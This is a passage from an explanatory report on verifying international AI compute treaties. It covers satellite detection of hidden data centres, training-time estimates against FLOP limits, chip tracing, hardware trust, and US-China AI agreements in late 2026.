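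A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on such a small building in satellite images. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a supermarket or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one small test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that if a state tried to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, others could not rule out its existence.

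How much this matters depends on the limit in the treaty. Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a fixed amount of compute: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. If the hidden chips ran at 40% of their top speed, they would reach these limits in the following times:

| Limit | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
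| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 10 months |

A hidden site of 10,000 chips probably could not exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but it could exceed one of 10^24. A treaty would therefore become harder to enforce if it lowered its limit to keep pace with better algorithms.

Investigators could also use sales records to look for hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expected that investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Smuggling makes the count harder, because a Chinese declaration would have to include chips that American law had forbidden anyone to sell to China. The United States would probably have to offer some kind of amnesty to get an honest declaration.

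### Secrecy and trust in the equipment

Verification can expose the secrets of a state or company that is following the rules. An inspector who counts missiles does not need to know how the warheads work, but to check a training run in detail, someone has to process the code, data and weights. These may be a company's most valuable property, or classified if they belong to an army. Shavit proposed hashes and the trusted cluster to protect such secrets, and Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make verification possible without exposing them.

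Both sides also have to trust the equipment. Nvidia is an American company, so China might suspect that the firmware on its chips sent Chinese secrets to Washington or failed to report American violations. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. Shavit recommended open designs that anyone could examine, but admitted that he could not fully solve the problem of hidden changes during manufacturing. Network taps and power meters are easier to trust because they are simple devices that the two sides could inspect together before installing them. A trusted cluster is harder to arrange because it has to be powerful enough to repeat parts of the training, and either side might distrust the supplier of its chips.

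Even a perfect record of a model's training would not show whether the model was dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Compute can be physically measured, but it reflects the effort behind a model and is a poor guide to how the model will behave.

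### Agreements in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international agreement uses chips or data-centre inspections to check how countries develop AI. There is some demand for such tools. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on ways to pace the automation of AI development.

The United States and China have made smaller commitments. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for dealing with incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Neither needs inspectors. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to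 keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Compute monitoring would do little to verify the Shenzhen commitment. Scharre and Lamberth warned that a rival probably could not observe limits on the use of AI in nuclear command. Running a trained model takes few chips, and counting chips would not show whether an officer or a program makes the final decision.
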